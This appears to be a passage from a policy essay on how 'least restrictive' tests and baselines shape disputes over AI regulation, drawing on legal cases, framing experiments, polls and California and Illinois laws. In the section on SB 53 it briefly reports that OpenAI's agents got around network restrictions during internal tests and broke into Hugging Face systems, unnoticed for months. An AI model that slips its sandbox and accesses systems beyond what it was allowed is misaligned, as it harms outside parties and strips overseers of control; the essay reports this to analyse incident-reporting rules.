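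An opponent of regulation can argue that training and using models is a form of expression, or that governments will abuse a power to license them. An advocate of restraint can argue that extinction is irreversible, or that people never agreed to the risk. Some of these arguments may be good enough to justify a firm limit. But each depends on claims about what matters or how people behave, and calling a policy "least restrictive" does not establish those claims.

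Anyone making the argument also has to specify how strong the protection is, because absolute priority is hard to defend. In its guidance on precaution, which Sunstein finds generally sensible, the European Commission urges that protecting health should take precedence over economic considerations. Sunstein objects that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and adds that large expenses can themselves damage health. Absolute priority for liberty has a similar problem, since sparing a developer one short report would not justify a large increase in the chance of a pandemic.

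Selgelid reports a related challenge from the philosopher Steve Clarke, who asks what a precautionary principle could add to cost-benefit analysis, which can already count serious risks. One could ask the same about a least-restrictive test, since cost-benefit analysis can also count lost liberty.

The best answer is probably that the people who do the weighing are biased. An agency that gets blamed for accidents may care too little about the freedom of the companies it regulates. A developer that profits from a release may underestimate the danger, as Fouchier's critics thought he did with his own virus. If such mistakes are common, a firm rule might produce better decisions than weighing each case. This is a reason to protect both liberty from officials and safety from developers. How much protection each deserves depends partly on which group makes the worse mistakes.

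Balancing also needs a defence. In the invented example, the best policy changes from no new rules to a long halt as w rises from just under 12 to just over 70. Better forecasts could improve the estimates of risk, but the legislature would still have to decide how much freedom or medical progress to give up for each percentage point of reduction in risk.

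## Which state of affairs counts as non-interference

The two sides in AI disputes tend to measure infringement from different baselines. Opponents of regulation usually start from a world in which the government has not acted, and advocates of restraint from one in which the company has not acted. This choice divides them more than anything else because it determines who has to justify their conduct before anyone looks at the evidence.

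Four baselines are plausible. They give different verdicts on the law that requires an outside examination before a frontier model's release:

| Baseline | Does the law infringe? | Does releasing an unexamined model infringe? |
|---|---|---|
| No state coercion | Yes | No |
| The status quo | Yes, if developers can now release models freely | Yes, if it adds to the danger people face now |
| The world before the risky activity | No, because nobody had such a model to release | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
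| Rights argued for independently | Only if developers have a right to release it | Only if people have a right against the risk |

### No state coercion

On the simplest baseline, people are free when the government is not threatening them with penalties. The best argument for it is that states, unlike companies, can fine or imprison people who never agreed to deal with them. The baseline is also easy to apply, because anyone can check whether a rule carries a penalty. The Nuffield Council's intervention ladder has a similar starting point. As Byskov explains, each higher rung requires a stronger justification, so doing nothing requires the least.

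The legal scholar Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that every society with private property involves state coercion. He was reviewing a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property merely stops other people from using force against the owner. Hale pointed out that the law also forbids them to touch the property peacefully. A man with no money must eat, but the law forbids him to eat any food that somebody owns or to grow his own on somebody's land, so property law helps force him to work on an employer's terms. The employer is under pressure too, because workers can refuse to work. Hale called all of this coercion but insisted that he was not condemning it.

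Frontier developers also depend on state coercion. A company can keep its model secret partly because the courts will act against anyone who copies it without permission, even if the copying damages nothing. Hale thought that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials would "neither add to nor subtract from" the constraint that the government enforces. By the same reasoning, a law that gives an outside examiner access to the model redistributes control that the state was already enforcing.

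Sunstein made a related argument about constitutional law in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. According to Bernstein's "Lochner's Legacy's Legacy" (2003), Sunstein thought judges of that era erred mainly by treating markets under the common law as part of nature, when the law had constructed them. The judges then used those markets as the baseline, so laws that redistributed resources looked like interference. Critics of Montana's Right to Compute Act could accuse its legislators of the same mistake, since the act treats existing ownership of computers as given and requires a compelling reason for limiting it.

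The historical part of Sunstein's argument is weaker. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) accepted that "Lochner's Legacy" was not legal history, and called Bernstein's article extremely valuable but incomplete. But property rights depend on law whatever the judges of 1905 believed.

Libertarians reply that Hale stretches the word "coercion" too far. An article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, makes the same complaint about the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used the word for nagging as well as physical violence. It argues that the two differ in kind because a spouse can leave a partner who nags. Likewise, an employer who declines to hire someone has not attacked him. Hale's usage also has strange results. If enforcing a right to exclude others is coercion, a law against stealing kidneys coerces patients who need one, and so does anyone who refuses to donate.

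This is a good objection to anyone who uses Hale to condemn markets. If every arrangement is coercive, that removes one reason for thinking the examination law is worse than no law, but it doesn't show that the law is better. Still, the libertarian reply does not justify the baseline. Police will use force to remove a peaceful trespasser, and a libertarian has to explain why the trespasser is the aggressor. The natural explanation is that the owner has a right to the land, which relies on a theory of rights.

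### The status quo

A more practical argument for the status quo is that people plan around existing rules, so changing the rules can hurt them even if the old ones were unfair. Hale accepted that removing inequalities might cause serious temporary dislocation. He also asked how far regulators should protect people who had bought shares at prices that reflected a monopoly. Investors who bought chips expecting AI training to stay legal could claim similar protection.

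The status quo is a problematic baseline because it changes, as a dispute from the Covid-19 pandemic shows. In *Why lockdown of the elderly is not ageist*, Savulescu and Cameron (2020) proposed that governments might release most people from lockdown but continue to isolate the elderly. They cited a study of Chinese cases in which about 1% of infected people in their 20s needed hospital treatment, compared with 18.4% of those over 80. They argued that if coercion is bad, coercing more people is worse. Because they thought the elderly would be in the same position under either policy, they considered keeping everyone else at home to be "levelling down", or making some people worse off for the sake of equality. David Blunkett, a former British home secretary, objected that dividing society by age was as wrong as separating people by race or gender.

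The selective policy restricts less than a general lockdown, because younger people gain freedom and older people lose none. But compared with life in 2019, older people lose up to a year of ordinary freedom that everyone else keeps. Savulescu and Cameron could use lockdown as the baseline because they assumed some loss of liberty was unavoidable. Motorniak, Savulescu and Giubilini (2023), in *Reelin’ In The Years*, use the same comparison and decline to discuss whether lockdowns are justified at all. They answer the objection that isolation harms older people's mental health by saying that it applies to every lockdown. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers a general lockdown, but not to someone who thinks people should have stayed free.

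Which policy is less restrictive also depends on how restrictions are compared across people. The selective lockdown is clearly milder when restrictions are summed over the population. If we consider only the person each policy burdens most, as Fumagalli recommends, the two policies may be equally restrictive, because that person could be the same isolated pensioner in both.

It is also unclear whether the policies are equally effective. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* (Cameron, Williams and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that projected about 470,000 deaths in the United Kingdom over 15 months with no restrictions, and about 47,000 if people over 50 drastically reduced their contacts while younger people lived normally. If Britain had adopted the selective policy in October 2020, the model projected about 48,000 further deaths over six months, whereas nearly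 85,000 people had actually died by early April. But Britain had often alternated between tight and loose rules, so these figures don't show how selective isolation would compare with a steady general lockdown. The model also leaves out the danger that more infections would produce new variants.

Cameron and colleagues conclude that a least-restrictive test can't settle the matter, because stricter measures often bring greater benefits. They would weigh a policy's benefits to the population against its burdens on the individuals it restricts, and ask separately whether the discrimination is proportionate.

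In AI, the status quo changes with every release. If a model becomes part of the baseline as soon as people are using it, the developer no longer has to justify the model's risks, but an official who wants to withdraw it has to justify doing so. A company could then become entitled to continue an infringement simply by acting quickly. A government could do the same by passing an emergency rule and later treating its repeal as the change that needs justifying.

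### The world before the risky activity

Taking the world before the risky activity began as the baseline avoids this problem. Whoever introduces a danger then has to justify it, however long other people have put up with it. Developers therefore have to explain why they may introduce frontier models, and the public does not have to show that it was entitled to a world without them.

A dispute over antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive drugs that used to kill them, shows how much this can matter. In *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, Johnson and Matlock (2022) imagine a gene that originated on intensive farms and protects bacteria from an important class of antibiotics. One policy would limit those drugs to the hospital patients who need them most. A second would cap doctors' prescriptions, ban the drugs in livestock farming, fine farmers who kept using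 them and tax some other antibiotics. They regard the second policy as more restrictive and accept an initial presumption in favour of the first. Supporters of the second could overcome that presumption by showing that their policy was significantly more effective and placed the burdens more accurately on the people responsible.

Fumagalli disputes both the ranking and the presumption. He compares a policy that denies antibiotics to some patients with one that changes prescribing more modestly and also upgrades sewage treatment. The upgrade would raise water bills or taxes for a great many people, but a patient with a lingering infection loses far more than a household with a slightly higher bill. He also notes that Johnson and Matlock say they weigh several values against one another. Anyone who does that will also choose the most effective or the fairest policy when all else is equal, so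 there is no special reason to start from the least restrictive one.

That criticism is fair. A presumption matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side it favors wins if neither side can prove its case.

Which policy gets the presumption also depends on the baseline. Johnson and Matlock treat a farmer's current use of antibiotics as a freedom that the second policy, a ban, would remove. If the baseline is instead the time before farmers used these drugs, the farmers have imposed resistant bacteria on everyone else, and the ban stops them from doing so. Johnson and Matlock partly allow for this when they say that burdens should fall on those who contributed to the problem.

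But if the baseline is an earlier state of the world, someone has to decide how far back to go. A farmer who makes bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, and so makes the drug useless, surely infringes on the patients who need it. Measured against the world before antibiotics, however, he infringes nothing, because he leaves patients roughly as well off as they were then. A state that makes a hospital switch off a life-saving diagnostic system likewise infringes nothing when measured against the world before AI. An advocate of restraint therefore needs a reason for excluding the dangerous model from the baseline while including the useful one.

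### Rights argued for independently

That reason has to come from an argument about what people are entitled to. On the fourth baseline, an infringement is a departure from a distribution of rights that one can defend on its merits. This baseline has the advantage of explaining why anyone should care about it. When a state abolished slavery, slave owners lost something compared with the status quo, but they had never had a right to it.

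In *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2019) use a baseline of this kind. They argue that, where possible, states should only force people to do what they already have a moral duty to do. Vaccinating a child places only a small burden on parents, so they think parents have a duty to do it and the state may punish those who refuse. If a developer has a duty to the public to carry out a safety check, a law requiring the check only makes the developer do what it already should.

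Quarantine is a harder case for this baseline. Giubilini and Savulescu think confinement is so burdensome that people have no independent duty to accept it. They still allow the state to confine people when an epidemic requires it, but say the state should compensate them. A state can therefore be justified in taking something that people had a right to keep. By analogy, it might owe compensation to a company that had to stop training models for years through no fault of its own.

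Hale noticed that people often call pressure they dislike coercive, meaning only that it is unjustified, and then condemn it for being coercive. The word "infringement" can lead to the same circular reasoning. If a release infringes the public's rights only when the public has a right against the risk, calling the release an infringement can't help prove that the right exists. The two sides have to argue about the right directly, and once they agree on it, they will have settled most of what they wanted the least-restrictive test to settle.

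### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the state replaced it in May, soon after xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a review of new laws, lists the main changes. Developers no longer have to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses that use automated systems for consequential decisions, such as employment decisions, no longer have to assess the systems' impact or run a risk management programme. They can also generally post a prominent notice on a website instead of notifying each person.

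If the baseline is no state coercion, Colorado removed several restrictions and kept a few. If the baseline is the status quo, the answer depends on whether that means the law on the books in April or what companies actually had to do then. The replacement withdrew protections that were on the books, as EPIC complained. But the old duties had never taken effect, so in practice the replacement took nothing away from the public and added a duty to give notice.

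Before the risky activity began, people made these decisions without the software. If that is the baseline, supporters of the old law can say that companies exposed applicants to a new danger and that the state then weakened its response. But human managers also discriminate, so supporters would need evidence that the software treats applicants worse than the people it replaced.

The rights baseline comes closest to what the parties argued about, and both sides appealed to equality. Supporters of the old law wanted to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department replied that the law itself violated equal protection because it effectively required developers to consider characteristics such as race and sex. Ranking the two laws by restrictiveness would not settle whether Colorado withdrew a protection it owed people, as the supporters' view implies, or ended an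 infringement, as the Justice Department's view implies.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI voluntarily paused training in 2026. No state forced it to, so on the first baseline the pauses infringed nobody's liberty. Giubilini and Savulescu distinguish between coercive and demanding policies. A policy is more coercive when the penalty for refusing is higher, and more demanding when complying is a greater burden. A voluntary pause is not coercive at all, but it may be a heavy burden on the company, and it could also delay treatments for patients.

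This allows a check on the argument from delay. Someone who opposes the examination law because patients will die during the wait should object just as strongly to a voluntary pause of the same length. If they object only to the law, their main complaint is coercion rather than the deaths.

There are good reasons to treat states and companies differently. A law can stop every developer at once, whereas a company pauses only its own work and can resume when it likes. But Hale would warn against making too much of this. He compared the tax on tobacco with the manufacturer's price, and noted that a smoker has to pay both or go without. Users also can't vote out a model's developer the way voters can remove a legislator, a disadvantage of private power that Hale did not mention in this comparison.

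"Voluntary" can also be hard to define. Hale imagined a motorist who offers to take care not to hit a pedestrian if the pedestrian pays him a thousand dollars. Although taking care would help the pedestrian, most people would call this a threat, partly because the motorist already has a duty to take care. Suppose officials told a developer to pause or face a licensing law. Someone who thinks the developer may train whatever it likes would call this a threat, but someone who thinks it already has a duty to pause would call it a reminder.

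Many people also think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The developer did not cause the disease that kills a patient during a pause, but it may have helped create the danger that harms the victim of a cyberattack. This distinction favours pausing over releasing, and it is probably the best reason for using the world before the risky activity as the baseline.

The distinction becomes less clear once a company has released a model. Hale points out that a motorist does nothing illegal by starting a car, and that the legal wrong is failing to stop it in time. People still say that he "ran over" the victim, as if he had done something further. A developer that leaves a model available after learning that criminals are using it is in a similar position and can hardly excuse itself by saying it did nothing.

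A government that leaves developers alone still enforces their ownership of the models. It is therefore more involved than the word "allowing" suggests, though much less responsible for an attack than the criminal who carries it out.

### The reversal test

People may defend a baseline only because they are used to it. This is a form of status quo bias, an irrational preference for the current state of affairs. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias in ethical arguments. The test is to ask someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad overall whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the present amount is better than both a little more and a little less. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

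Bostrom and Ord applied the test to human intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it with medical technology would also oppose lowering it, so they need a reason to think the current average is about right.

The pace of AI development could also go up or down. Suppose a politician opposes the examination law because it would delay models by six months, but also opposes a subsidy that would bring them forward by six months. The politician should explain why the current pace is close to ideal. It would be a surprising coincidence if it were, because the pace depends on things like the supply of chips and the mood of investors, and nobody set it to balance medical benefits against the risk of catastrophe.

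Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test for people who think a change in either direction would be bad. In an AI version of the test, an earthquake damages chip factories and slows development, and a government pays companies enough to restore the old pace. Years later the factories recover, and development will speed up unless the government stops paying. Someone who supported the payments at first and would not end them now apparently does not object to a faster pace, and so has some reason to support the payments even without an earthquake. Someone who would end the payments is at least consistent in preferring the old pace.

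An enthusiast who opposes the examination and supports the subsidy passes the test easily, and so does an advocate of restraint who takes the opposite positions. Either could still be badly wrong about the risks.

People who favour the current pace of AI development may have good reasons. A sudden halt could break up research teams, and a sudden acceleration could overwhelm safety staff. These disruptions are a reason to change the pace gradually, but they become a weaker reason to keep it the longer the benefits of a new pace would last. Some human traits might be near their best level because they adapted over a long time, but the AI industry is too young for that argument to have much force.

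The test also compares only consequences. Someone may oppose the examination because it is coercive and oppose the subsidy because it takes money from taxpayers, without believing that the current pace is best. For the same reason, the test cannot show that a developer has a right to release a model or that the public has a right to refuse the risk.

Finally, the result of the reversal test depends on which quantity one tests. The status quo in AI could mean today's models or today's rate of progress. Keeping the models as they are would require a complete halt to AI development, while keeping the rate would mean accepting more capable models every year. A person could call either one leaving things alone, and the test gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

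## Evidence that classification and wording change the verdict

Judges choose a baseline when they classify a burden on speech. The Supreme Court has done this for two laws meant to keep children away from sexual material online. Both laws also made it harder for adults to see that material, some of which they have a constitutional right to see. In 2004 the Court treated the first law as suppressing adults' speech and blocked it. In 2025 it called a similar burden "incidental" and upheld the second law.

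The classification determines what the government has to prove. Strict scrutiny includes a least-restrictive test. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that a law not be substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains. Rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, requires a reasonable link to a legitimate interest.

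### Filters or age checks

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court considered the Child Online Protection Act, a federal law that set a penalty of a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for knowingly posting material "harmful to minors" for commercial purposes. Publishers could avoid conviction by proving that they had checked visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card. The parties agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

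The challengers proposed filtering software as a milder alternative. With filters, adults could see lawful material without identifying themselves, and parents could switch them off. Filters could also block foreign sites, which the law did not reach. One witness thought those sites held 40% of the harmful material. A commission set up by Congress had scored two kinds of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, compared with 5.9 and 5.5 for two kinds of age check. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that the government had to prove filters less effective and had not done so. The Court kept the law on hold and sent the case back for trial.

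Justice Stephen Breyer applied the same standard in dissent and reached the opposite result. He argued that filters were already part of the status quo, in which children were still finding pornography. "It is always less restrictive to do nothing than to do something," he wrote. He compared filters alone with filters plus age checks, and thought the combination would protect more children while placing a modest burden on adults.

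Kennedy answered that filters were a real alternative because Congress could do more to encourage them, for instance through incentives for schools and libraries. Breyer objected that this reasoning would count impractical measures as alternatives. Filters might work as well as age checks if the government gave every parent a free computer with a filter and trained them to use it, but he did not think this made filters a practical alternative.

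Opponents of a pre-release examination for AI models face Breyer's objection when they propose liability as the milder option. If liability law already applies and models still cause harm, a defender of the examination can say that the opponents are offering the status quo. The opponents then need to propose stronger liability and show that a legislature could realistically enact it.

### One Texas law under three standards

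The Supreme Court case *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if children get access as a result.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority in 2004, wrote for a 6–3 majority that states may keep children from this material and may therefore ask for proof of age. He reasoned that adults have no right to avoid the check, so the burden on their right to see the material was incidental and only intermediate scrutiny applied. Under that standard, Texas did not have to rule out milder measures, and Thomas upheld the law even assuming that filters would work as well or better.

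The verdict depends largely on how one describes the adults' right. An identity check restricts a right to see the material, but not a right to see it after showing identification. An advocate of restraint similarly defines a right narrowly by saying that owning a computer never included a freedom to endanger other people.

Other judges had classified the same law differently:

| Court or judge | Classification | Standard | Verdict on the law |
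|---|---|---|---|
| District court | Restricts adults' protected speech by content | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| Court of appeals | Regulates material that minors have no right to see | Rational basis | Upheld |
| Supreme Court majority | Burdens adults incidentally | Intermediate | Upheld |
| Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting | Burdens adults directly | Strict | Might survive, if nothing milder works as well |

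This is better evidence than a comparison of the two Supreme Court cases, because it involves different classifications of the same law. The two courts that chose a more lenient standard upheld the law, and the one that applied strict scrutiny blocked it.

But Kagan's dissent suggests that the classification did not have to decide the result. She thought Texas might be right that filters could not match age checks, and if so, the law would pass strict scrutiny. Thomas doubted that strict scrutiny could be so lenient. He counted only one free-speech case in which the Court had held that a law triggered the standard and satisfied it.

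Kagan also accused the majority of choosing a standard to reach the result it wanted. Thomas accepted that strict scrutiny would threaten ordinary identity checks in shops, and replied that such a long-standing practice deserved respect. If Kagan was right, the classification and the verdict shaped each other. The rulings therefore show that classification changes what a government must prove, but not how often it changes who wins.

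### Why the two cases are hard to compare

The federal law was harsher than the Texas law. It carried criminal penalties, and prosecutors could charge publishers who had checked ages, leaving them to prove in court that they had done so. The Texas law carries civil penalties, and the state has to prove that a website failed to check ages. Thomas relied on this difference when he described the federal law as a ban on adult speech and the Texas law as a lesser burden.

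The technology had changed too. The factual findings behind the 2004 decision dated from 1999, when about two in five American households had internet access. By 2024, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. Thomas was the only justice who took part in both decisions, so the change of justices might partly explain the different verdict.

Courts can agree that a burden on speech is incidental and still apply different standards of review. The Congressional Research Service describes two appeals court decisions, issued on the same day after the Texas ruling, in which both courts considered the burden incidental. One court applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on referring minors for gender transition procedures, and the other applied rational-basis review to a licensing law for online auctioneers.

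A court reviewing a pre-release examination requirement under the First Amendment would face the same choice. If it decided that the law directly restricts a developer's speech because of its content, the state would have to show that published reports and liability would protect the public less well. The state probably would not have to show this if the court treated the law as a safety rule with an incidental effect on speech. Montana's Right to Compute Act writes the strict test into the statute, so state officials cannot benefit from the second classification.

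### Experiments on wording, action and defaults

Psychologists, unlike courts, can change a description while keeping the facts the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

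Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the safe programme. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

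AI policies are easy to describe by the benefits they preserve or by those they destroy. In the invented example used earlier, an audit preserves 85% of a model's benefits, so it destroys the other 15%, which an opponent would naturally mention.

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but could also kill. Many people would vaccinate a child only if the vaccine killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, and among them the average limit was about 5. Reluctance grew when people were told that the vaccine endangered only a particular group of children, even though no test could identify the group and the overall risk was the same.

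The later evidence is mixed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the vaccination studies had not established a general bias. In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a related experiment with about 300 people and found that they judged harm more severely when someone caused it by acting than by failing to act.

Omission bias could help either side in a dispute over AI, depending on what a person counts as the action. Someone who sees releasing a model as the action may accept many deaths from delay to avoid fewer deaths from the model, while someone who sees regulation as the action may make the opposite trade. Treating harm from action as worse than harm from inaction is also not always a bias, because a developer may owe more to strangers it endangers than to patients it fails to cure.

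William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested in 1988 whether people are more likely to choose an option when it is already in place. They gave 486 students a series of decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance or divide a road-safety budget. Some students read a neutral version, and others read that one of the options was the status quo. Options were generally more popular when they were presented as the status quo. Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios with 311 people in 2021 and found strong support for the effect in three, including the budget decision, but not in the fourth, a choice of car colour.

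The budget result is the most relevant to AI law, because the students were making public policy. It suggests that a pre-release examination requirement might become more popular simply by being in force. But none of these experiments had participants judge who was infringing anyone's rights.

### Does description change opinions about AI rules?

The most useful recent experiment on AI regulation is from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were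 national or international.

Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and too small in China to be statistically significant. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Political ideology made no clear difference.

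Lundgren and Tallberg's study is weaker evidence of framing than the disease problem. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, but a rule that puts safety first is a different policy from one that puts innovation first, so respondents may have been reacting to the substance. The study also introduced each topic with a balanced account of benefits and risks, which probably reduced the influence of any one description.

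*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compares people who see AI as a risk with people who see it as an opportunity. Support for regulation was more closely tied to ideology and emotion in the first group, and to opinions of the policies themselves in the second. These are correlations, so they don't show whether hearing AI described as an opportunity would change someone's mind about a law.

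### Polls on blocking state AI laws

Pollsters have asked Americans several times whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that researches marriage and family life, commissioned two polls from YouGov. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports the first, taken in the weeks before the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium from its budget bill. The institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports the second, about an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill. For *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), YouGov asked a much larger sample a plainer question.

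| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | The AI moratorium | 55% opposed, 18% in favour, 27% unsure |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | American voters | A provision in "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 57% opposed, 19% in favour |
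| YouGov, 26 November 2025 | 14,928 US adults | "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | No two of the five answers exceeded 50% together |

The institute's two results are almost identical, although the second question added a military spending bill. With 763 people in the June poll, the sampling error alone is about 3.5 points either way. Opposition in YouGov's own poll was very probably below 57%. The wording could explain the lower figure, but YouGov's sample also differed because it included adults who had not voted, so the polls can't isolate the effect of a phrase.

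Sponsors choose words that suit their case. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reports strong opposition to a ban on "state AI safety laws". That phrase assumes the laws provide safety, which few people want to ban. The group, which opposed the ban and called it reckless, worked with the pollster Echelon Insights. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, published its own poll alongside a statement from one of its lawyers that AI is "an expressive tool". A Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters found that they ranked safeguards ahead of innovation, and Fox News warns readers that question wording and order can influence results.

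The questions from YouGov and the institute's November poll both describe the federal government as blocking something and the states as losing a power. Neither mentions developers. A question about whether Congress should "protect people who build AI from fifty different sets of rules" would describe roughly the same policy and would probably get more support. A supporter of the moratorium could fairly complain that the existing questions describe what the states would lose but not why Congress might want to stop them.

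### An experiment on who is called the infringer

No published experiment appears to have varied which side is called the infringer while keeping the facts of an AI policy the same. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. All participants would read about the same pre-release examination, the six-month delay it would cause, the estimated number of cyberattacks it would prevent, and liability as a milder alternative.

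One group would then read that the state is restricting companies' freedom and must show that nothing milder would work. Another would read that companies are exposing the public to danger and must show that they cannot deliver the benefits more safely. A third would read only the facts. All three would then say whether the law should pass. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups.

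The experiment should also vary the evidence. Half of each group would read that liability prevents as many attacks as the examination, and half that it prevents only a tenth as many. If only the label mattered, support for the examination would be the same in both halves. If people weighed the evidence, support would be much higher among those who read that liability prevents fewer attacks, whoever was called the infringer. Researchers could give the same materials to judges, who have more practice at setting labels aside but also work with rules that attach consequences to labels.

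I expect the label to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In the original disease problem, the share choosing the safe programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed, so about half of people would apparently have made the same choice either way. Lundgren and Tallberg found that even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of their support scale. Kennedy and Breyer agreed that the government had to justify the federal law under strict scrutiny, but disagreed about whether filters were an alternative and how well they worked.

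If people oppose the examination when they read about companies being restricted, but support it when they read about the public being endangered, their answers depend on something other than the facts they were given. Even a very large framing effect would not show which description is right.

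## Four AI measures tested from both sides

An opponent of regulation looks for the policy that burdens developers least at a given level of safety, while an advocate of restraint looks for the one that endangers the public least at a given level of benefit. Four measures from 2025 and 2026 can be tested both ways. The mildest makes developers publish their safety plans, and the strictest would ban superintelligence.

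### Published safety plans in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the main duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and tell the state's emergency office every three months about risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model, set up channels for whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney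 general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

For an opponent, the infringement is the state forcing companies to write and publish documents, and the milder alternative is voluntary publication, which some developers practised before the law. For an advocate, the infringement is releasing a model whose dangers outsiders cannot learn about, and the safer alternative is disclosure checked by an independent party.

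SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Critics had objected that SB 1047 created new liability for harm, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and made cloud-computing firms check their customers' identities. A least-restrictive test can't show that Newsom was right to prefer SB 53, because a duty to publish a plan does not protect people as well as a working shutdown switch.

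Critics can object to the cost of compliance, which rises when each state writes its own version of the law. Supporters reply that the duties fall on very few companies, which can reuse much of the paperwork. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois' law largely tracks those of California and New York. The maximum fine is also only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, which keeps the burden light but makes the fine a weak deterrent.

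A better complaint is that the paperwork may achieve little. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate policy "for real". Opponents can call the extra document a waste, while advocates can use it to argue for audits.

Incident reports are also limited because a company can report only what it has noticed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and security tests between May and July 2026 and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the law probably would not have produced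 a warning between May and the audit.

If the reports contain only what companies would have published anyway, voluntary publication is just as effective and an opponent has good grounds to reject the law. If they reveal serious dangers and developers still release the models, an advocate will want something stronger. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In November, California recommended further legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026), which suggests that state officials want more protection than disclosure provides.

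### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois added outside audits in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The revenue threshold is again $500 million. The Daily Herald reports that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. After objections from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, lawmakers clarified who may carry out an audit and how to protect trade secrets. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, so no developer has had to undergo an audit yet.

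In an audit of this kind, the auditor checks whether the company does what the law and its own framework require, whereas in the pre-release examination an outsider tests the model itself. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following it. But the audit does not delay any model's release, so the argument about patients who die waiting for a cure does not apply to it.

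Opponents object that the state makes a company open its records to outsiders and pay them to look. Advocates object to the company exposing people to danger while relying on safety claims that nobody else has checked.

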